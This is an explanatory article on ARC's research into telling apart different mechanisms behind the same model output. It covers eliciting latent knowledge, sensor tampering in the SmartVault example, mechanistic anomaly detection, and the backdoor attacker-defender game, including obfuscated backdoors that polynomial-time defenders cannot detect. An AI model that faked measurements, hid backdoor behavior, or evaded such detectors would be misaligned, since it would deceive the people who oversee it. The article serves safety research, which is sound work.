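# Can different mechanisms behind the same behavior be efficiently distinguished? Paul Christiano's question

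## What the question asks

A single AI model can sometimes produce the same output for quite different reasons. Distinguishing mechanisms means identifying which reason produced the output for one model on one input. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems doing what their operators intend, posed the general problem in December 2022 in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. He asked whether, when a model can arrive at an output in two clearly different ways, there is always a fast procedure that tells them apart. He guessed there was maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of "yes" is both true and strong enough for his intended use, catching AI plans that corrupt the measurements people rely on.

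### A diamond in a vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published a year before the question. It describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with cameras and a huge number of actuators that are too complicated for a person to operate. A machine-learning model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the cameras will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage looks best to human judges.

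Suppose the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond sitting on its pedestal. The plan may stop the thief, or it may end with someone feeding the camera a fake picture that looks just as good. The second case is sensor tampering, which means making the measurement come out well without the outcome it is supposed to measure. If faking the picture is easier than guarding the diamond, a search that ranks plans by their footage will tend to find plans that fake it.

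The predictor must have taken the fake into account somehow to forecast the footage. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called such information latent knowledge, and they named the task of getting a model to report it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to train an add-on to the predictor, called a reporter, on questions about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answers. But two very different reporters do equally well in that training. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while the human simulator outputs what a person would believe after watching the footage. They agree wherever people judge correctly, but give different answers when the footage fools people.

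By late 2022 ARC had turned to the reasons behind the forecast. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano's account of joint work with Mark Xu, starts from a set of situations where the diamond appears safe and really is. Some explanation in terms of the model's weights, which Christiano calls the normal reason and writes as π, accounts for the forecasts in that set. Roughly, the explanation is that cameras pick up light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame resembles the last. When the model forecasts a safe diamond on a new input, one checks whether π still accounts for that forecast.

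If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but now because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, while the swap is an enormous disturbance that the robber designed to leave no trace.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the general form of this check. Let f be a numerical property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, let D be the training set, and let x\* be a new input. The task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same factors that make f vary across D. Looking for unusual inputs is not enough, because the model may process an unusual input in the usual way or an innocuous one in a new way.

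In the simplest version, the explanation splits into N separate reasons with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and preparing the training data carefully keeps the bad reasons below a small fraction ε of the total. Any collection of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total might then be the full set of good reasons. A cautious checker flags the new output if even one such collection fails to account for it.

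All this needs a looser notion of explanation than proof, since nobody expects to prove much about how a large network comes to treat objects as permanent. ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that stays open to revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/ln² N twin pairs. We then notice that if x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. All the known corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30%. For the pair x and x + 1, the same first estimate falls to almost zero once we notice that one of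 the two numbers is always even. The paper lists six properties that an algorithm for weighing such arguments ought to have, but in 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no algorithm with all six.

### The formal statement

To state the problem without the diamond, let f be a function that outputs 0 or 1, and let x₁ and x₂ be inputs with f(x₁) = f(x₂) = 1. Suppose mechanism A produced the output on x₁ and mechanism B produced it on x₂. A discriminator takes any x with f(x) = 1 and returns the mechanism responsible. In December 2022 Christiano badly wanted an example of a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient discriminator, but he had none.

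One commenter restated the discriminator as a procedure that takes two inputs and determines whether they share a mechanism. This changes little when there are only two mechanisms. A procedure that labels single inputs can compare two by labelling both, and one that compares pairs can label a new input by comparing it with a known example of A.

The simplest case is a circuit C(x) = A(x) or B(x), where A and B are separate sub-circuits. When C outputs 1, the discriminator can run A and B on x and report which of them returned 1. If both did, the output had two sufficient causes, and the discriminator should report both. This takes no more work than computing A and B in the first place.

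### Existence, search and length

Three claims hide in the phrase "can be efficiently distinguished":

1. *Existence*: for every model M there is an efficient discriminator D.
2. *Search*: there is one efficient algorithm that takes any model M and outputs a discriminator for it.
3. *Length*: for every model M there is an efficient discriminator that takes roughly as many bits to write down as M does.

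In a comment on Christiano's post, listed on LessWrong under *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Joe Benton distinguished whether a discriminator exists from whether it can be found. A method for finding one implies that one exists, but a discriminator can exist without anyone knowing how to find it from the model. Benton thought this was true of Christiano's main example, a test for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass. Better tests exist, but nobody knew a general method that would have produced them from the flawed one.

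For a single fixed function, the claim that a discriminator exists is nearly trivial. A function of three-bit inputs has eight possible inputs, so a table with eight entries is a perfect discriminator. A table also works for any other finite function if its size is ignored, though for 256-bit inputs it would need 2^256 entries, about 10^77. One way to make the claim substantive is to take a family of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … on ever longer inputs and require the discriminator for fₙ to run in time polynomial in n. Another is to keep a single function and limit the discriminator's size and running time to something comparable to the model's own. The second approach suits neural networks better, since an actual network does not come as a member of an infinite family.

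Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2022) in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gave an example in which a short discriminator exists but seems hard to find. He took the circuit "A or B" and let C be an obfuscated version of it, which behaves exactly the same but whose workings are infeasible to read. A discriminator can undo the obfuscation and then check whether A or B is true. It is short, because C has to contain the obfuscation's secret key and so takes more bits than the discriminator. Clean copies of A and B would also work, without any key. But somebody who has only C would have to recover A and B from a program built to hide them, which looks hard. Theorems about obfuscated circuits have since sharpened that intuition. The example assumes that C still has two mechanisms after obfuscation, which a proper definition would have to settle.

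In his reply to Benton, Christiano gave up the literal search claim because of this case. He didn't consider it much of a loss, because he argued that finding the key is no harder than finding the obfuscated circuit. If gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains a neural network) can find the circuit, it can also find the key. He wanted to replace the claim with a weaker one, in which the search algorithm receives the model and a string of advice that is no harder to learn than the model was.

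A discriminator's length affects how hard it is to find. Brute-force search through strings of k bits takes up to 2^k tries, so given some way to score candidates, finding a discriminator no longer than the model takes about as much computation as finding the model did. But gradient descent is not brute force, and ARC's post concedes that it might learn one thing more easily than another of comparable length. Training could therefore plausibly find a short discriminator, but shortness doesn't guarantee that it would.

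### Why discrimination came before explanation

ARC's plan at the time had three steps: formalize heuristic arguments, find explanations of a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular output happened because of a given explanation. Christiano considered the second step the most likely to fail. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* frames this worry as two conjectures. *Tractability of explanation* is the conjecture that one can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions, which keep people safe, from bad ones, which only make them look safe. *Tractability of discrimination* is the conjecture that one can efficiently find a discriminator between the good actions and the bad. Christiano was inclined to extend both conjectures to any two clearly different mechanisms, and to rely on special features of tampering only if the general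 versions turned out false.

Asking for an explanation demands more than asking for a discriminator. An explanation that fits the real diamond and not the faked one, plus a way to check whether it applies to a given input, is itself a discriminator, but a discriminator could sort every input correctly without explaining anything. ARC hoped to learn explanations in parallel with the model, using no more computation than it takes to find and run the model. The simplest reason for hope was that an explanation might need fewer parameters than the model it explains. Christiano gave up on this as a general rule because patterns in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, can take more bits to describe than the rules that produce them.

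Christiano nevertheless worked on discrimination, because its failure would do more damage. In the ELK report, the problem was that people cannot correctly label the cases that fool them, so training cannot tell the direct translator from the human simulator. If discrimination is intractable, even perfect labels for every situation, however complex, would not let training produce an honest reporter, because no reporter that training can find computes the right answer. Christiano wrote that "eliciting" would then be the wrong word, since in a deep sense the model would not even "know" that it was tampering.

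Christiano also thought that if someone understood why discrimination is always tractable, a very similar argument would more likely than not apply to explanation. He was interested in bare existence, the weakest of the claims, for a similar reason. If it is false in general, someone should be able to give a counterexample. At the end of 2022 he had no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample to either.

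### No definition of "distinct"

Christiano never defined "distinct mechanisms", and he was open about this; finding a formal definition was part of the project. A careless definition would make the conjecture trivial. There are 2^(2^n) ways to sort the n-bit inputs into two groups, and far fewer programs of polynomial length, so almost every sorting has no efficient discriminator, and the conjecture would be false if any sorting counted as a difference of mechanism. Counting only the differences that some fast test could detect would make it true by definition. Christiano saw this second danger and warned against gerrymandering the categories to avoid an awkward example.

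The same imprecision troubled readers of the MAD proposal. In the discussion under that post, Ramana Kumar suggested that a predictor's version of object permanence might really be a group of circuits that behaves like object permanence on the training data, and that these circuits might still explain the forecast after the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that he would accept a predictor however alien, but he wanted to know what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond appear undisturbed, and he could not construct a case that worked. Kumar later called the approach unfalsifiable, though he was not very confident of this. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for safe-looking diamonds still applies, and he thought those two conditions contradict each other.

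Later work at ARC has not made the question precise. A former ARC researcher concedes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it is always "a little fuzzy" what it means to have explained a model's behavior well enough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by an ARC researcher, says more bluntly that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC uses the word "mechanistic" without clearly defining it.

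Christiano offered an informal test in the comment that introduced the obfuscated circuit. Suppose a heuristic argument shows that C(x) often equals 1 on random inputs, and the argument treats two cases, A and B, separately. He asked whether there is a generic way to find either an efficient algorithm that distinguishes A from B, or an improved argument that unifies them, showing they were never fundamentally separate.

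The circuit C(x) = "A or B" shows how each outcome might look. If A is true with probability a and B with probability b, and nothing is known to connect them, the presumption of independence gives C(x) = 1 with probability a + b − ab. This estimate treats A and B as separate contributions, and running the two sub-circuits sorts the inputs by which of the two is true. But if A tests whether x is even by dividing by two, and B checks whether the last binary digit is zero, the same argument gives ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾, when the true probability is ½. Once we notice that a number is even exactly when its last binary digit is zero, one argument covers both cases and there no longer seem to be two mechanisms.

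A counterexample to the conjecture would have to fail both halves of the test. The unifying half is harder to rule out, because a single argument for both cases may exist even if nobody has found it yet.

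## Test cases: prime numbers, the Game of Life and determinants

Christiano's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a whole number n is prime. To run it, you pick a random whole number a smaller than n, called the base, and find the remainder when a^n is divided by n. The number n passes if the remainder equals a, written a^n = a (mod n). Repeated squaring keeps the calculation fast even when n has hundreds of digits.

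Every prime passes, whatever the base, and very few composite numbers do. Below 1,000, 171 numbers pass with base 2, and the textbook chapter *Primes — Probably* finds only three composites among them: 341, 561 and 645. Of these, 341 and 645 fail with base 3, but 561 passes with every base. Composites that pass with every base are called Carmichael numbers, and the four smallest are 561, 1105, 1729 and 2465.

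561 passes because a^561 = a holds modulo each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) = 1 (mod p). For these three primes, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560, so a^560 = 1 (mod p), and multiplying by a gives a^561 = a (mod p). If p does divide a, both sides are 0 modulo p. Since 3, 11 and 17 are different primes, an equation that holds modulo each of them also holds modulo their product, 561.

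ARC's post gives the general rule as "p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p dividing n". This leaves out the condition that n must have no repeated prime factor. The number 9 satisfies the rule, because its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but it fails the test because 2^9 = 512 leaves remainder 8 instead of 2 when divided by 9.

A prime satisfies the rule trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number satisfies it through several coincidences among its factors. Christiano treats these as two mechanisms, though one rule covers both and he considered looking for a precise sense in which they are not distinct. The rule only explains why a given number passes. Estimating how many numbers pass still takes two separate arguments, one about how common primes are and one about how often the coincidences occur together, so the rule does not really reduce the two mechanisms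 to one.

### Two tests that separate them

The Miller–Rabin test uses square roots of 1. Modulo an odd prime, only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared. Modulo a product of different odd primes there are others, because a number can equal 1 modulo some of the factors and −1 modulo the rest. The test writes n − 1 as an odd number times a power of two, raises the base to the odd number, and then squares repeatedly. For 561 we have 560 = 35 × 16, and base 2 gives:

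| Power | 2^35 | 2^70 | 2^140 | 2^280 | 2^560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Modulo 561, the square of 67 is 1, although 67 is neither 1 nor −1 (which equals 560). This can't happen modulo a prime, so 561 is composite. The Miller–Rabin test shows that 561 is composite for all but 10 of the bases from 1 to 560.

The 67 also reveals factors of 561. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561 and neither 66 nor 68 is, each must share a factor with 561, namely 33 and 17. *Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (2025) points out that Miller–Rabin reveals factors in this way whenever it exposes a Carmichael number. The post adds that a short list of small bases could replace the random ones if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. Levent Alpöge proved this hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of certain functions connected with the primes, in November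 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the computer checks of the proof finished without errors. Separating primes from Carmichael numbers this way therefore no longer requires randomness.

The other test is a randomized form of AKS, named after Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, who in 2002 gave the first provably polynomial-time algorithm for primality. It replaces the base with a + X, where X is an unknown. When n is prime, expanding (a + X)^n modulo n leaves just a + X^n, because n divides every coefficient in between. With a = 1, those coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5 for n = 5. For n = 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6, so 4 is not prime. For n = 561, the coefficient of X³ leaves remainder 187 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime either.

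When n is large, the expansion has far too many coefficients to write out. The test therefore sets X^r = 1 for some small r, so higher powers wrap around and only r coefficients remain. If n is composite, the two sides then differ with high probability. If r = 1, then X = 1 and the condition becomes (a + 1)^n = a + 1, which is the Fermat test again.

### Deriving the better test from the worse one

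Efficient discriminators exist, so primes and Carmichael numbers are not a counterexample to the conjecture. Christiano worried about how anyone would get from the Fermat test to an efficient discriminator. People knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found tests without its false positives. The better tests are also somewhat more complex, so they might be much harder to learn for a training process that had learned the Fermat test.

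Christiano wanted a program that takes the Fermat test, an explanation of why it usually works and a piece of advice, and returns a correct primality test. The advice has to be shorter than the test and explanation together, or it could contain the answer. As a stylized example, the advice might identify certain parts of the Fermat test to randomize. Christiano had no such scheme, but he thought one was plausible, particularly for AKS. The case r = 1 makes it easy to see why, since AKS is the Fermat test with a polynomial in place of a number.

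Miller–Rabin is also closer to the Fermat test than it looks. A standard way to compute 2^561 modulo 561 reads the binary digits of the exponent from the left and passes through 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280. These intermediate values already contain evidence that 561 is composite, because 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67 and 2^280 leaves 1. But we know this is evidence from a theorem about square roots modulo primes. An automatic method would have to manage without being told any facts about numbers, which Christiano called a tall order. ARC nevertheless made finding such a method one of its two approaches to discrimination, alongside searching for harder cases.

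The comparison with sensor tampering runs as follows:

| Searching for a prime | Guarding the diamond |
|---|---|
| A number n | A sequence of actions |
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond |
| n is prime | The diamond is safe |
| n is a Carmichael number | The camera is showing a fake |
| n must also have some property P | The plan must also work under difficult conditions |
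| Miller–Rabin or AKS | A discriminator for tampering |

Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers would hardly ever meet one, but they become a problem when a search also selects for a property P that is rare among primes and common among composites. In the extreme case where P is "divisible by 3 and larger than 3", no prime qualifies, and the first number with P that passes the Fermat test for every base is 561.

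In the vault, a more capable thief plays the part of P. Fewer honest plans succeed against such a thief, while a fake picture may work as well as ever. ARC expected that if keeping people safe goes on getting harder, actions that tamper will eventually outnumber actions that protect. (One reader objected that a predictor in this position merely lacks a capability.)

### Gliders and determinants

Christiano gave two easier cases in the comment that introduced the obfuscated circuit. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and update at each step according to how many of their neighbors are alive. A glider is a five-cell pattern that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

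Suppose the input x fills a 1,000 × 1,000 square in the middle of a 10,000 × 10,000 grid, and the game runs for a million steps. The output is 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge is ever alive. When the output is 1, the cause is usually a glider, which needs about 18,000 steps to cover the 4,500 cells between the square and the edge. Much more rarely, the cause is something else, such as a larger pattern called a medium-weight spaceship. The causes are easy to tell apart by watching what reaches the edge.

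That assumes somebody recognizes a glider. ARC argued that a search could find gliders too, even though their description is long. Gliders matter to the output only because they often form by chance in a random grid. A search through random patterns that uses as much computation as the model's simulation should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they appear in the simulation. The same argument helps less with a mechanism that is too rare to appear in a feasible search.

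The other case uses determinants. The determinant of a square matrix is found by adding and subtracting products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. A choice that avoids all the zeros is called a perfect matching, because it pairs every row with a different column. If there is no perfect matching, every product contains a zero, so the determinant is 0. The determinant can also be 0 when the products from several perfect matchings happen to cancel.

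To tell which happened, keep the zeros where they are and redraw the other entries at random. Here is how this works modulo 101:

| Matrix | Determinant | After redrawing | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5), (0, 0) | 0, from the pattern of zeros | (7, 2), (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 2), (3, 6) | 6 − 6 = 0, from cancellation | (4, 1), (2, 5) | 20 − 2 = 18 |

A nonzero result proves that a perfect matching exists. A zero can also occur when a perfect matching exists, if the terms happen to cancel. For a 2 × 2 matrix without zeros, the chance of this is 1 in 100, and redrawing the entries makes the chance of getting zero every time as small as one likes. Christiano's version used large sparse matrices in which about 1% of the patterns have no perfect matching, and did the arithmetic in a field large enough to make cancellation extremely rare.

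One can also skip the redrawing and look for a perfect matching directly. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that this takes only polynomial time, although there are n! possible pairings. In June 2026, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues proved in *Bipartite Matching is in NC* that a deterministic algorithm can do it very quickly on many processors in parallel.

Christiano credited Dan Kane with this kind of example, and especially with a harder version based on exact matching. In that version, each nonzero entry is red or blue, and the question is whether some perfect matching has exactly k red entries. If we multiply every red entry by a variable x, the coefficient of x^k in the determinant is the sum of the contributions of exactly those matchings. If the top row of the earlier matrix (1, 2), (3, 6) is red, the determinant is 6x − 6x. The coefficient of x is zero because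 two matchings cancel, and the coefficient of x² is zero because no matching has two red entries. Redrawing the entries as before gives 18x, so the coefficient of x is now nonzero while the coefficient of x² is still zero.

Random redrawing still works, but for decades nobody had a deterministic method. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the problem in 1982, and a randomized algorithm followed a few years later. *The red-blue-yellow matching problem* (March 2026) still described a deterministic algorithm as "yet to be found". *Bipartite Exact Matching in P* (Du, April 2026) gave one for bipartite graphs, the case that matrices produce, using on the order of n^6 arithmetic operations. It replaces the random entries with fixed ones, chosen so that the matchings within a block cannot cancel completely once the graph has been split into suitable blocks. A computer has checked the proof except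 for eight steps that the formal version takes as hypotheses. The lack of a deterministic algorithm did not count against Christiano's conjecture, because he accepted a discriminator that uses randomness.

### A harder case: the Jacobi symbol

Cryptography looks like a better place to find a counterexample, because it is designed to hide structure. The following example was made up for this discussion and is not one of Christiano's.

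Let N be the product of two odd primes p and q, and let y be a number that shares no factor with N. The number y is a square modulo p if it has the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by p. The Jacobi symbol of y modulo N is +1 if y is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo only one. For N = 15, both 4 and 2 have symbol +1, because 4 is a square modulo both 3 and 5, and 2 is a square modulo neither.

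A procedure much like the one for finding greatest common divisors computes the symbol quickly without using p and q. Anyone who knows p and q can quickly tell the two cases apart. Cryptographers assume that without them, no efficient procedure does noticeably better than guessing. They call this the quadratic residuosity assumption.

If "square modulo both" and "square modulo neither" are two mechanisms, this looks like the example Christiano wanted. We can estimate how often each case occurs and add the estimates, ¼ + ¼ = ½. But we can also reach ½ without mentioning the cases. Multiplying by a fixed number whose symbol is −1 turns every +1 into −1 and every −1 into +1, so there must be equally many of each. No comparable argument is known for primes and Carmichael numbers. By Christiano's informal test, the symbol example therefore looks like a single mechanism with a hidden detail. That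 reading seems better, though it is hard to insist on without a definition of "mechanism".

Someone who still counts two mechanisms has to say whether N is fixed. If N is built into the function, a short discriminator with p and q built in exists, and the only difficulty is finding it. If N is part of the input, no discriminator can store the factors of every N, and the hardness assumption would then rule out an efficient discriminator.

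A fast way to factor N would break that assumption, and in November 2026 there were rumors that OpenAI or Anthropic had one. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of November 25. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the accompanying guidance still suggested 3,072-bit RSA, which depends on factoring being hard, as a stopgap. A day later, Tangermann wrote in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA. As far as is publicly known, the assumption still stands, but nobody has proved it, and it could fail even if nobody finds a fast way to factor.

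### Christiano's odds

Christiano saw two considerations in favor of the general claim. It would be odd for a circuit to contain hidden structure that affects its output yet leaves no detectable trace, and he still knew of no counterexample.

He didn't put much weight on either. The Fermat test's result depends on whether n has factors, but the test doesn't produce any, and a nonzero determinant guarantees a perfect matching without identifying one. Hidden structure can therefore affect an output while staying implicit, even if it has so far always turned out to be detectable. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence, because they are hard to find in general and nobody can say exactly what would count as one. For example, whether the Jacobi symbol refutes the conjecture depends on how one counts.

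He also had two reasons for doubt. First, a statement about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he had never seen anything much like it, so he thought "the odds are against it". Second, there was no automatic way to strengthen the Fermat test. He concentrated on that example because it looked the most hopeless, and said that solving it would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the rest.

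For these reasons, Christiano guessed that there was a 20% chance that some version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. His probability that some version is true must therefore have been at least 20%. The guess was still high enough for him to treat the question as a significant priority until someone ruled the claim out.

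## Proofs and experiments on detecting a second mechanism

Without a definition of "mechanism", nobody can prove a theorem about Christiano's general question. ARC therefore turned to a special case in which someone deliberately inserts the second mechanism. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its output on rare inputs, called triggers. A backdoored model has two known mechanisms, its ordinary computation and the inserted change. Whoever made the change knows the triggers and can easily check a detector's answers.

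ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the wider motive for this work is concern about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training to get the chance to behave badly later. Such a system would resemble a backdoored model because it would act like a cooperative system on nearly all training inputs and differently on a few others.

### A game with a random trigger

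In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues set up a game between an attacker and a defender for a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a given size.

1. The attacker picks a function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
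4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the whole function, can draw more inputs from D, and has to say which pair it is.

The defender always has an input to examine. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that someone who has only the model may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x\*. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x\* could start with the function that outputs 1 on x\* and move the 1 to another random input. The defender would then see a random function and a random input on which it outputs 0, which is almost always what the defender would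 see if the function were unmodified.

### Defense by relearning

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F, written d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 above some cutoff have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two different numbers, they can't output 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

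Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of winning tends to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. Otherwise, the attacker can win by using d equally likely inputs that F can label in every way, with the labels chosen at random. Changing one input's label gives another random labelling, so the defender can't detect the change. This attack needs ε to be at least 1/d because each input has probability 1/d.

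When ε is much smaller, the defender can relearn the function. Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 examples, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the output on the input in question. The chance that these examples include any input on which f and f\* differ is at most 20%, so the defender usually predicts from data that f would have labelled the same way. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. The proof guarantees that, with these numbers and enough repetitions, the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

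The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. But if F is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate any function in F from random labelled examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the defense efficient.

The reverse does not hold in general. Christiano and colleagues built a counterexample from 2^n random functions, in a setting where every program can consult a shared table of random bits. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible f\*, yet no efficient algorithm can learn the functions.

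### Looking inside a decision tree

Christiano and colleagues found a defense for decision trees that, unlike relearning, uses information about how the function computes its output. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely and no path tests the same bit twice, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k, because k bits have to match.

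In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1,000 lie at depth 30 or more, and a random input reaches each of those with probability at most 1/2^30. The chance of reaching any of them is therefore below 1,000/2^30, which is less than one in a million.

A trigger, by contrast, has to reach a deep leaf if ε is small enough. Suppose x\* ends at depth k in f and at depth k\* in f\*. Any input that matches x\* on all the bits along both paths ends at the same two leaves, so f and f\* differ on that input too. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k\*) of all inputs, and this share can't exceed ε. If ε is 2^−59, then k + k\* must be at least 59. Since x\* is random, k is almost certainly 29 or less, in which case k\* is at least 30.

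The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches depth 30 or more and be wrong less than one time in a million. This requires only one run of the tree and no other examples. A very deep leaf means the output depended on an unlikely combination of many bits, so the defender is examining the mechanism itself. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense.

One possible defense for Boolean formulas is to check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be rare for random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It computes "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ" correctly except on the input where every bit but the last is 1, yet on random data every gate receives every combination of inputs with probability at least 1/8. Expanding the formula exposes a separate term, "x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ₋₁", which is true with probability only 1/2^(n−1). A defense may therefore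 have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defense exists for formulas in general.

### When the circuit hides the change

For general circuits of polynomial size, the answer is no. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

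This supports the intuition behind Christiano's obfuscated "A or B" circuit. In the worst case, nobody can efficiently detect the second mechanism from the circuit alone. Every such circuit still has a discriminator, which compares the input with x\*. This discriminator is short because it only has to store the n bits of the trigger. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that a discriminator can be found efficiently, but not the claims that one exists and that it is short. Even that refutation applies only to someone who has nothing but the finished circuit.

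ARC answers that a developer has more than that. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger, and a record of how training built the model might serve the same purpose. In its 2026 overview, ARC plans to watch training and note each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. These notes would provide the kind of advice that Christiano's weakened search claim allows. ARC has also suggested a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation. It is still unclear how to describe the structure, and ARC concedes in the overview that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example.

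*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that knowing the training procedure is enough to recover a backdoor's trigger rule if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. Training that successfully installs such a backdoor also learns the rule that defines its triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install the backdoor.

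Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defense both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when recovering the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and someone trying to catch the first case of sensor tampering has none.

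In ordinary training, unlike in the game, nobody sets out to obfuscate the model, and ARC thinks it unlikely that anything as precise as the proof's construction would arise by accident. But trained networks are already hard to interpret, so ARC takes the possibility of a looser kind of obfuscation seriously. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesizes that standard safety training can take the attacker's role.

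The random trigger, however, helps the defender. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also notes this when it compares the game with one in which the attacker picks the inputs. Relearning works because a fresh sample will probably miss a random trigger. But in a deceptively aligned model, the inputs that set off bad behavior would depend on the model's own reasoning, and a replacement trained the same way might develop the same flaw. ARC therefore has more hope for mechanistic defenses, though it has few examples of them.

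### A conjecture that explanations exist

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* addresses the related problem of explanation. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings so that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

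There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Under a random rearrangement, each has a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number of such cases is about 2^n. For n = 10 that is 1,024, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^445. A circuit that flips every bit has none, because it turns the final n zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice. For each circuit with the coincidence, some advice makes the program accept, but no advice does so for 99% of random circuits. The advice serves as an explanation but need not be a proof. If the program had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, meaning that every unsolvable puzzle of a very broad kind has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

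If the conjecture is true, surprising behavior in these circuits has an explanation that a computer can check quickly, but finding that explanation could still be infeasible. A discriminator would also have to decide whether the explanation of a model's usual behavior covers one particular output, and the conjecture does not provide a way to do that. Even so, ARC says that a disproof might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

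### Quirky language models

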